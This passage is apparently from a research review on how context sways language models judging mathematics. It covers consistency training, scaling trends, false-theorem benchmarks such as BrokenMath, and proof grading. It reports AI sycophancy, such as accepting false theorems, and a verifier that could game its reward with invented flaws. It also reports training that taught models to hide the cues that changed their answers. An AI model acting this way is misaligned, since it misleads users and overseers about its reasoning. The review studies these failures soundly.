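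A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and justifying it with a flaw that was not there, much as ChatGPT located Karagila's supposed mistake in a step that his proof does not contain. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The checking model produced these ratings, so they are not an independent measure of the improvement.

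When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof scores 0 if it claims success and up to 0.24 if it accurately reports the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

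The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, using many attempts and checks for each problem, and mathematicians reviewed its best proofs. This is good evidence that training can improve a model's judgement on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in unfamiliar contexts. The verifier was trained on problems and proofs with the same grading instructions each time, and the benchmarks vary the mathematics but not the wording of the request.

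A verifier trained in this way could still misjudge a proof when the request begins "Where is the mistake in the incorrect proof that". But a developer could add such requests to the training prompts without collecting new scores, since the request does not change the score a proof deserves. Experiments on consistency training give some idea of whether this would also protect the model against other misleading remarks.

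### Consistency training

Consistency training usually starts with the model's answer to a plain question. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and trains the model to give the original answer anyway. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer, so the method also works on questions that nobody can mark, but it can make the model consistently wrong if its original answer was wrong.

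Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for language models in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-3.5 on questions with a suggested answer and tested it on different questions. Before training, the model gave a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when that answer was suggested. After training, the difference was 3 points. Training the model instead on its own answers to questions without suggestions reduced the difference to 16 points, so only part of the improvement came from learning to ignore the suggestion.

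They also tested eight biases that had not appeared in training. The average effect fell from 43 to 27 points after this training, and to 38 after training without suggestions. But some biases hardly changed. The effect of including an argument for a wrong answer in the prompt fell only from 67 to 59 points, and a preference that depended on the order of two options fell from 51 to 49.

Chua and colleagues suspect that a planted argument works differently from a suggested answer because the model copies faulty steps from it. This is a serious limitation for checking proofs, since the irrelevant part of a chat may include a bad argument. Karagila's conversation with ChatGPT contained several, all written by the model. When the order of the options affects the model's judgement, the prompt contains no extra text that the model could learn to ignore.

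Results for newer models are similar when the cue stays the same. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the method. One trains the model to reproduce its original reply, and the other trains it to reproduce the internal states it had while reading the plain question. They trained on one set of questions and tested on another, the academic exam MMLU. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong answer.

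| Model | Before training | Matching replies | Matching internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Matching replies helped every model and had little effect on accuracy when there was no suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, was tested with its reasoning switched off and improved by only about 3 points. The percentages are not expected to reach 100, because a model sometimes chooses the same wrong answer without any suggestion. The questions were new, but the cue was again a user's opinion, so the table does not show how the models would respond to other kinds of context.

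### Consistency with unfamiliar cues

Training on a planted argument does not always protect models against other cues either. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to ignore arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on difficult exam questions with this cue and five others. Matching replies reduced the average effect of the other five cues in Llama, but not in gpt-oss-20b. It made gpt-oss-20b more susceptible to a wrong answer planted earlier in the model's side of the conversation.

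After the training, both models also mentioned a cue less often when it had changed their answer to the suggested one. The training rewards a model for reproducing the original reply, which doesn't mention a cue because the original prompt contained none, so the model also learns not to mention cues. A user who reads the reasoning is then less likely to notice why the verdict changed.

Imran and colleagues proposed an alternative that compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Suppose that it does so in 40 per cent of its replies with the cue and 5 per cent without it. The reward for a reply is

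−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the reply gives the suggested answer and 0 if it does not. A reply that follows the cue receives −0.21, and one that does not receives +0.14. As the two rates approach each other, the rewards shrink to zero. Since the reward ignores the rest of the reply, the model remains free to mention the cue.

This method directly reduces the difference between the two probabilities of a given verdict. When there are only two possible verdicts, that difference is D. The method reduced the average effect of the five unfamiliar cues in both models and largely preserved the models' tendency to mention the cues. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for matching replies, but it used more computing power because each question required 128 replies with the cue and 128 without it.

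Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared these three methods and a fourth, which matches attention patterns, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every method reduced the effect of the cue used in training, but was less effective against five other kinds of cue. The method that matches replies lowered the rate at which Llama followed these other cues by only 0.05 percentage points.

The familiar cue always came before the question in training, and moving it could also restore much of its effect. Among cues that were initially similarly persuasive, matching internal states removed 82 per cent of Llama's wrong responses when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17 per cent when it came after them. Varying the cue's position during training helped when the cue came at the end of the prompt but, in Llama, halved the benefit when it came first.

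None of the methods taught the models to distinguish good hints from bad ones. On questions that a model had answered wrongly without help, a hint naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as one naming another wrong answer. A model that ignores every hint has a D of zero, so by definition its judgements do not depend on context, but it is less accurate when it cannot answer the question itself and the hint would have helped.

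Gupta and colleagues tried to teach a model a more sensible response to hints, using a version of the Bayesian example. They shifted the model's original probabilities towards the suggested answer, as though the hint had a stated probability of being right, and trained the model on answers sampled from the adjusted probabilities. With four options, a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 12. An undecided model that gave this answer a probability of 0.25 should raise it to 0.8, while a confident model that gave it 0.01 should raise it only to about 0.11.

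The models did not learn this distinction. In Gemma, correct hints lost 1.45 times as much influence as wrong ones, compared with 1.26 times under ordinary reply matching. These results show that training on answers calculated by Bayes' rule may not be enough to make a model weigh evidence by that rule. They come from two small models trained on 1,213 questions, so they do not establish that larger models would fail too.

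Other evidence suggests that the training left the underlying mechanism in place. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as carrying cues to the answer. Gupta and colleagues took questions on which a cue still misled the trained models and replaced these heads' activity with their activity on the plain question. This corrected between 60 and 91 per cent of the errors, depending on the method and model, while replacing the activity of random heads corrected at most 12 per cent. Consistency training seems to have reduced the influence of these heads without removing it, which may help explain why moving the cue was often enough to mislead the models again.

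Sadrieh found a similar limit when training with a penalty for giving different answers to different wordings. In both Llama models, the penalty made the probabilities more similar across the wordings used in training, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks and wordings. Such results are the strongest objection to the view that developers can train context dependence away one cue at a time. They do not rule out that training on a much wider range of cues could work, and since training did help with some unfamiliar cues, models can learn more than the exact examples.

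### Longer reasoning before an answer

Step-by-step reasoning can help without training on any particular cue, because the model's verdict can then rest on the calculation instead of a first impression. In the Bayesian example, this corresponds to a larger L. But the prompt can also steer the reasoning.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities on six models. They used about 3,000 questions with definite answers, roughly 40 per cent of them mathematical, and asked for either an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning. Some prompts added a wrong answer that the user favoured, and others attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. The table shows how often a model adopted the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion.

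| Model | User, immediate answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, immediate answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

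Reasoning made five of the six models less likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion, often by a large margin, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it about twice as often when it reasoned. All six models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the exception shows that reasoning does not protect every model. The models were also more easily swayed when their original answer had been wrong, as one would expect if suggestions have more effect on an uncertain model.

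Reasoning helped the same five models resist both the user's opinion and the professor's, so the improvement was not specific to one cue. But both cues named an answer, so this is a fairly narrow test. Reasoning also reduced the effect of made-up words on exam answers, though only up to a point.

Feng and colleagues also found questions on which a model resisted the suggestion when it answered immediately but accepted it after reasoning. On questions with definite answers, the reasoning often contained contradictions, calculation errors or invented facts that supported the suggested answer. Its length, vocabulary and sentence structure were nearly the same as in reasoning written without a suggestion, so a reader would have to check the argument to notice these faults.

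The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token to track the balance between the original and suggested answers as three open models reasoned. The models already leaned towards the suggestion before writing anything, but the lean could grow or reverse. When it reversed, the text rarely corrected the user's mistake explicitly. The outcome therefore depended on the reasoning the model went on to write.

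Consistency training can fail if its example replies leave out the reasoning. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a version of gpt-oss-20b that was trained on replies with no separate reasoning and learned to skip its own. Chua and colleagues avoided this by including step-by-step solutions among their examples. Before consistency training, GPT-3.5 gave a coherent argument for the wrong answer in 27.2 per cent of its replies to MMLU questions with a misleading cue, and afterwards it still did so in 15.1 per cent.

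## How context dependence changes with model size and generation

Developers often release a model in several sizes, trained in similar ways on similar data. Comparing these sizes is the most direct way to see how scaling affects context dependence. Comparing an older model with its successor isolates the effect of size less well, because the two usually differ in training and use of reasoning as well as in size, but it shows whether the models people use are improving.

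In the previous section's Bayesian example, a misleading prompt had the most effect on a reader of moderate skill, which is a reason not to expect a simple trend.

### Changes of format

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied a slight change of context, the layout of the prompt. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They measured how much the format affected the way a model combined the words of the question, rather than only counting changed answers.

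Their method starts from the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer. They hide some of the words in the question and the answer options, record the new score, and repeat this for every combination of words. If v(T) is the score when the model sees only the words in T, the "interaction" of a set of words S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

with the sum running over every subset T of S. For two words, this is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. It captures what the words contribute jointly, as "green" and "hand" do in "He is a green hand", where together they mean a beginner.

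One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the format switched a model's reply from dogs to chickens. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the model had lost the combination that pointed to the right answer.

For each sizeable interaction, Qin and colleagues divided the change between two formats by the average size of the two values, then averaged the results. This score is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if every interaction triples, and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Within a series of models, larger models scored lower. Instruction-tuned models also scored lower, and adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the score considerably.

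The scores are falling, but even the best is high on a scale that ends at 2. Most of the improvement came from interactions among a few words, while interactions involving more than two-thirds of the words stayed almost as unstable in the larger models. That could be a problem for mathematics, where a judgement may depend on many parts of a proof at once, though Qin and colleagues tested short questions on science and academic subjects, not proofs. Interactions can also change without changing the answer. When a model gave the same answer in two formats, 60 to 80 per cent of its main interactions had still changed substantially. The score therefore correlates with how consistently models answer, but it measures instability that can lead to a flip rather than how often answers flip.

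### Mistakes planted in a solution

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, used actual, though elementary, mathematics. They gave 13 models the opening steps of a solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it. In one test, they changed the result of a calculation to a wrong one, such as 9 × 4 = 15. In another, they left the calculation correct but added that the problem's author believed something else, such as 40 + 5 = 4. Each test used 100 randomly chosen problems.

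Three of the models are from Mistral and vary widely in size. The table gives the percentage of problems they solved.

| Model | Correct steps | With arithmetic error | Correct steps | With author's false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | 86 | 79 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 | 98 | 96 |
| Mistral Large (675B) | 97 | 89 | 96 | 95 |

To compare all 13 models, Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy with the altered steps by its accuracy with the correct ones, and fitted a line to this ratio against the logarithm of model size. A tenfold increase in size raised the ratio by 0.194 for arithmetic errors but by only 0.026 for the author's false claims. These slopes are rough, partly because the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini do not publish the sizes of their models. The researchers assumed 500 billion weights for a small model, 1.2 trillion for a medium one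 and 2 trillion for a large one. The line also combines model families that differ in much more than size. The Mistral models, whose sizes are published, show a similar pattern.

The flatter slope is poor evidence that scaling does little against sycophancy. Even Ministral 3B kept 92 per cent of its accuracy when it read the author's false claim, so larger models had little room to do better. In the Mistral models, the loss fell from 58 points to 8 for arithmetic errors and from 7 points to 1 for false claims, about a sevenfold reduction in both cases. The second ratio is rough, because one point here is a single problem. The false claims were also easy to reject, and more believable ones might have misled more of the large models.

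When GPT-4o-mini read that 42 + 14 = 54, it continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash called a similar error a typo and recalculated. Ministral 8B did not accept that 40 + 5 = 4, but after reading it, reinterpreted a problem about doing five more squats each day. It treated the daily increase itself as growing by five and answered 60 instead of 45.

These results are encouraging for proof checking, since a checker must not build on a false step. But the task was to complete a solution rather than judge it, so a model that continues from a wrong number may be following its interpretation of the task.

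### Contest problems told as stories

*From Abstract to Contextual* tested 61 models on contest problems set in scenarios and found a partial improvement with size. In the harder of its two versions, the reader has to work out some of the conditions. For example, a story might give the number of different pairs that a set of indicator lights can form (300) instead of the number of lights (25). The table shows the results for two families of models on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for secondary-school students.

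| Model | Original (%) | Story (%) | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 62.5 | 14.6 | 47.9 | 77% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 72.9 | 30.0 | 42.9 | 59% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 73.8 | 42.1 | 31.7 | 43% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-32B | 57.1 | 27.9 | 29.2 | 51% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 42.9 | 30.9 | 42% |
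| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 57.1 | 24.1 | 30% |

The largest OpenMath-Nemotron model lost slightly fewer points than the 14B model, but it seems to reverse the trend because it lost 51 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 43 per cent for the 14B model. Its percentage is higher because it did much worse on the original problems. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the loss in points is misleading, since it lost the fewest in its family only because it could solve hardly any of the problems to begin with.

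These drops are mostly not context dependence in the sense used here, because the story is relevant context and the harder version adds calculations not required by the original. GPT-5 classified the errors that three models made on stories whose original versions they had solved, and attributed about 80 per cent to a wrong translation from the story into mathematics. Larger models translated better. On average, Qwen3-0.6B extracted the right mathematics from 42.8 per cent of the stories and Qwen3-32B from 75.0 per cent. Larger models were also more likely to solve a story they had translated correctly. Qwen3-0.6B then reached the right answer 13.5 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-32B 64.9 per cent.

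Scaling therefore improved the use of relevant context, but a model could improve at that without getting better at ignoring irrelevant context. The easier version of the stories, which retells the problem without hiding any conditions, is closer to a pure change of wording, although the model still has to translate the story into mathematics. Even on this version, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 81.2 to 67.9 per cent.

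### Evidence from outside mathematics

*PHRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, appears to show the opposite trend. Each question comes with a true background passage or with one of several false ones, into which the researchers introduced a single error. Eighteen models answered every version ten times. The researchers classified each reply by whether the model accepted the false statement, bypassed it or corrected it. All figures in the table are percentages, except the points lost.

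| Model | Right, true passage | Right, false passage | Points lost | Accepted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 38.0 | 6.5 | 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.8 | 39.6 | 7.2 | 44 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 39 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 43.8 | 2.2 | 47 | 26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.5 | 41.0 | 7.5 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 33 | 39 |
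| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2 | 29.5 | 1.7 | 25 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 31.9 | 2.3 | 41 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4 | 40.9 | 7.5 | 39 | 19 |

In all three families, the false passages lowered the larger models' scores more than the smaller models'. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop of the 18 models, at 16.9 points, and corrected the false statement in only 3.7 per cent of its replies. Its replies averaged about 45 tokens, which leaves little room for visible reasoning.

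Larger models also corrected the false statements more often, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply more gullible. Part of the explanation may be that the baseline is a question with a true passage rather than a question with no passage. If larger models gain more from useful background, they will lose more when a false passage replaces it, even if the false statement misleads them no more than it misleads small models. Correcting the statement also did not guarantee a correct answer. Qwen3-235B corrected it in 39 per cent of replies, but it both corrected the statement and answered correctly in only 25 per cent.

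False passages that misreported the conditions of the problem reduced accuracy the most. For example, if a passage gives the wrong temperature for a reaction, a model that calculates with that temperature answers a slightly different question. Passages that introduced outdated scientific theories were easier to dismiss as irrelevant, and models kept about 98 per cent of their accuracy when they read them. The rising trend in *PHRBENCH* therefore mostly concerns false information that looks relevant.

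*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found that the effect of context on shopping decisions did not reliably shrink in larger models. The study tested 12 models, including Gemma 3 models from 4 to 27 billion weights and Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion. Each model chose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after the treat or upgrade prompts. Step-by-step reasoning could increase the effect.

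Sun and colleagues designed the prompts to leave the usefulness of the products unchanged, but someone who wants a treat may reasonably prefer a different product from someone replacing a broken one. An ideal adviser would therefore not give every shopper the same advice. In this respect, the experiment is more like asking whether a theorem is interesting than whether a proof is valid.

### Requests to prove false theorems

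A request to prove a false theorem implies that a proof exists. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BROKENMATH*, built a large test from such requests. They collected more than 600 problems from school mathematics competitions held in 2025, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. GPT-5-mini then used each solution to write a false but plausible version of the problem.

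One original problem is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. In the altered version, the model must show that the difference is 40, which is wrong. Another problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version is to prove that it has none. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed all the altered problems, improved the wording and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to spot. Of the 504 problems left, 321 originally required a proof and 183 a final answer.

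A reply counted as sycophantic if the model failed to notice the flaw and offered a proof of the false statement. It did not count if the model recognised that the statement was false, or if it restored the original theorem without saying so and proved that instead. GPT-5-mini classified each reply by a vote across three calls. On 250 replies that the researchers had labelled themselves, this method matched their labels 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for the ten models and how often each solved the original problems.

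| Model | Solved the original (%) | "Proved" the false theorem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| o4-mini | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 55.6 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.3 | 56.3 |

These models are now outdated, but the pattern is still informative. Better problem-solvers tended to accept fewer false theorems, with a correlation of −0.62. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an exception, since it solved more of the original problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro but accepted almost twice as many false theorems. The only clear comparison within a family is between the two Qwen3 models, where the larger one did worse.

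A model might accept a false theorem because the problem is too difficult for it to detect the error. Petrov and colleagues tested this by comparing proof problems whose original version a model had solved with those it had not. GPT-5 accepted 21.5 per cent of the false versions of problems it had solved and 47.7 per cent of the others, so difficulty matters a great deal. But difficulty does not explain the Qwen3 result, because on problems they had solved, the 4B model accepted 43.8 per cent of the false versions and the 235B model accepted 55.6 per cent. This comparison is approximate, since the two models had not solved exactly the same problems and an automatic grader decided which proofs were correct.

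Most models were also more likely to accept a false theorem when the task was a proof than when it was a final-answer problem of similar difficulty. The gap was 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.3 points more likely to accept a false theorem in a final-answer problem. A test based on numerical answers can therefore underestimate or overestimate how often a model accepts false theorems in proofs.

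The main results do not measure context dependence directly, because every model saw each false theorem in only one context. A neutral question, such as whether the statement is true, would have provided a comparison. Two further experiments changed the context but kept the theorem the same. In one, telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it lowered its rate by 34.1 points. In the other, editing the conversation so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion raised the rate by up to 15.6 points. Neither change affects whether the theorem is true, so both results show context dependence in a mathematical task. The first also shows that context dependence can help the user.

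### False theorems from research papers

Dekoninck and Vechev also work on MathArena, a platform that keeps testing new models on new mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, the platform's collection of false research claims. The researchers took statements from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026 and altered each one so that it had to be false if the original was true. For example, they might reverse an implication or restate a conjecture that the paper disproves. A member of the team reviewed all 87 items.

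A model passes an item if its reply identifies the statement as false or acknowledges that it cannot prove it, and fails if the reply claims a proof. Another language model grades the replies, which is fairly easy because it only has to check whether a reply attempts a proof, not whether the argument is sound. The table compares these results with two measures of mathematical skill: research questions with definite answers, also taken from recent abstracts, and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

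| Model | False claims | Research questions | Olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7 | 67.0 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2 | 45.0 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 58.0 | 47.0 |

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by 34 points on the false claims but by only 7 on the research questions and 3 on the olympiad. With 87 items, a difference of 34 points is too large to be sampling noise. This is the best evidence so far that a single new generation can greatly reduce the tendency to accept a false theorem. It is not clear from the scores whether size, training or longer reasoning caused the improvement.

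Models that did better on the research questions did not always do better on the false claims. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more of the research questions than Step 3.5 Flash but passed the test on half as many false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as good as GPT-5.4 on the research questions but far behind it on the false claims.

The 29.0 per cent of false competition theorems that GPT-5 accepted in 2025 cannot be compared directly with the 28.3 per cent of false research claims that GPT-5.5 accepted in 2026. Research claims are much harder to refute than altered competition problems, and difficulty raised the rate for most models in the earlier test, so the similar figures do not show a lack of progress. Progress can be measured only between models that attempted the same items, and on these items GPT-5.5 is well ahead.

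A model that answered every request with "I cannot prove this" would get a perfect score on this test, because none of the 87 statements is supposed to be true. GPT-5.5 evidently does not do this with competition problems, since it scored 98 per cent on the olympiad. Mixing true statements with the false ones could show whether it has become more reluctant to prove true research claims.

GPT-5.5 was also about twice as stable as GPT-5.4 in the test with made-up words. The *Beyond Benchmarks* results do not include Claude Opus 5 or gpt-6-astra, the two models that barely reacted to objections about moral stories, so it is unknown whether they would be as steady when asked to prove a false theorem.

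### Why the trends disagree

Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly when given a true passage, and a false passage makes a fraction f of those answers wrong. If the false passage never corrects a wrong answer, accuracy falls by a × f. A model that knows more can therefore lose more accuracy, even if it is no easier to mislead.

This explains the entire rising trend in Qwen2.5. The smallest model lost 16 per cent of its correct answers when given the false passages, and the other three each lost about 15 per cent. The loss in percentage points doubled because accuracy with the true passage rose from 24.6 to 52.2 per cent. But the share of correct answers lost rose from 5 to 19 per cent in Qwen3 and from 5 to 15 per cent in Llama, so these families became more vulnerable by either measure. Both calculations use average accuracy,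 so answers that changed in opposite directions can cancel out.

Weak models can also seem robust because they fail to use the misleading text. In the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance of the false statements rose with model size from 32 to 60 per cent, then fell to 44 and 39 per cent. The smallest model bypassed the false statement in 60 per cent of its replies, but it answered only a quarter of the questions correctly even with a true passage, so it probably had not recognised that the false passage was wrong. The Llama models show a similar rise followed by a slight fall.

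The Bayesian example predicted this shape, although other explanations are possible. With a shape like this, the choice of sizes can determine the result. A researcher who compared the 1.5B and 7B models would conclude that scaling makes models more suggestible, while one who compared the 7B and 72B models would conclude the opposite.

Training can affect context dependence as much as size does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 85 per cent of its accuracy when contest problems were rewritten as stories, while a fine-tuned version of the same size lost 52 per cent. Later training can also increase the loss. DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B solved slightly more of the original problems than Qwen's own version but fewer of the stories. Among the models that Petrov and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b accepted about half as many false theorems as the larger Qwen3-235B. Even within a family, developers may not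 train every size in the same way, so a trend with size is not always an effect of size.

Training can also make a newer model worse for reasons unrelated to context. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) tested models on claims about what would have happened under different circumstances. GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 20 per cent of the invalid claims, compared with 75 per cent for the older GPT-4-Turbo. It usually responded to the rest by saying that the answer depended on missing information, rather than endorsing them, and it gave this reply to 92 per cent of all the claims. When Chang required the final verdict to follow from the model's own written analysis, GPT-5.2 hedged less, without any retraining. The low score therefore seems to come from a tendency to answer cautiously, so this regression between generations is not evidence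 that GPT-5.2 depends more on irrelevant context.

The studies also use contexts that call for different responses, so there is no reason to expect one trend for all of them. A model should ignore capital letters and an author's claim that 40 + 5 = 4. It has to interpret a story that contains the problem, and it should give some weight to a remark about what a shopper wants.

Only the false-theorem tests come close to measuring mathematical judgement, because the model has to decide whether a statement can be proved. The tests with planted errors and contest stories involve mathematics but ask for solutions. The other studies concern science, shopping, causal claims or general exam questions. They show how context dependence can change as models grow, but they don't test whether it changes the same way when a model checks a proof.

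For mathematical judgement itself, the only evidence on size comes from one pair of Qwen3 models from 2025, in which the larger model did worse. The evidence on generations is better. Neither supports a floor on the failure rate, since one pair of models cannot show that the rate will stay high, and GPT-5.5 had less than half as many failures as GPT-5.4. But the Qwen3 result, like the rising losses on science questions, counts against the idea that making models larger is enough by itself to remove context dependence.

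## Grading proofs, and the checks placed around the grader

A grading model reads a finished proof and judges how good it is, which is close to what Karagila asked ChatGPT to do. Researchers use such models to score benchmarks, and developers use them to reward other models in training, so several groups have measured how the grade depends on what the prompt contains. The prompt always includes the proof and usually the problem. It may also include a reference solution (a known correct proof) and a marking scheme (the points each part of an argument earns).

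A marking scheme and a reference solution are both relevant context, but for different reasons. A marking scheme changes the question, because "four points out of seven" has no definite meaning until someone decides what earns four points. A reference solution, which leaves the question unchanged, can help a weaker grader find an error, though a perfect checker would not need it. The wording of the other instructions is irrelevant as long as it sets the same standard.

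### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 145 problems from six competitions and had three models write a proof for each. Experts graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded proofs from this collection with different material in the prompt. The table gives their average distance from the experts' grades, with the average signed difference in brackets. A positive signed difference means the model was too generous.

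| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
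| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Every model graded too generously when it had only the problem and the proof. Giving them the marking scheme helped most, partly because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues had a model write a new scheme from the same instructions, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement before deciding on a grade, so their grades were not fully independent of models' judgements.

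The reference solution lowered the average grade from all six models when it was provided on its own, but raised it by 0.3 to 0.8 points when added to the marking scheme, where it also made five of the models less accurate. A well-calibrated grader's average over the whole set should stay about the same when it gets extra information, because some proofs will look better and others worse. The models' averages moved, so even useful context can bias grades in a way that its content does not justify.

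The largest changes were on individual proofs, including one that o3 had written for problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition. With the reference solution and marking scheme, the o3 grader identified an inequality in the proof that fails for some values, and gave it 1 point. With neither, it described the proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. The error is in the proof itself, so a careful reader could have found it without help. Sampling noise may explain some of the gap, but the case was not isolated. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements, all of at least four points, and found that 80 per cent combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental errors.

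Without the extra material, o3 also distinguished less sharply between good and bad proofs. It overrated proofs that the experts had scored 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points, and it gave proofs that the experts had scored 5 to 7 0.8 points less than it did with the material. A grader that cannot tell whether an argument works will tend to give good and bad proofs similar grades. This fits another finding, that o3 was too generous on problems it could not solve itself.

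### Planted errors and prompt templates

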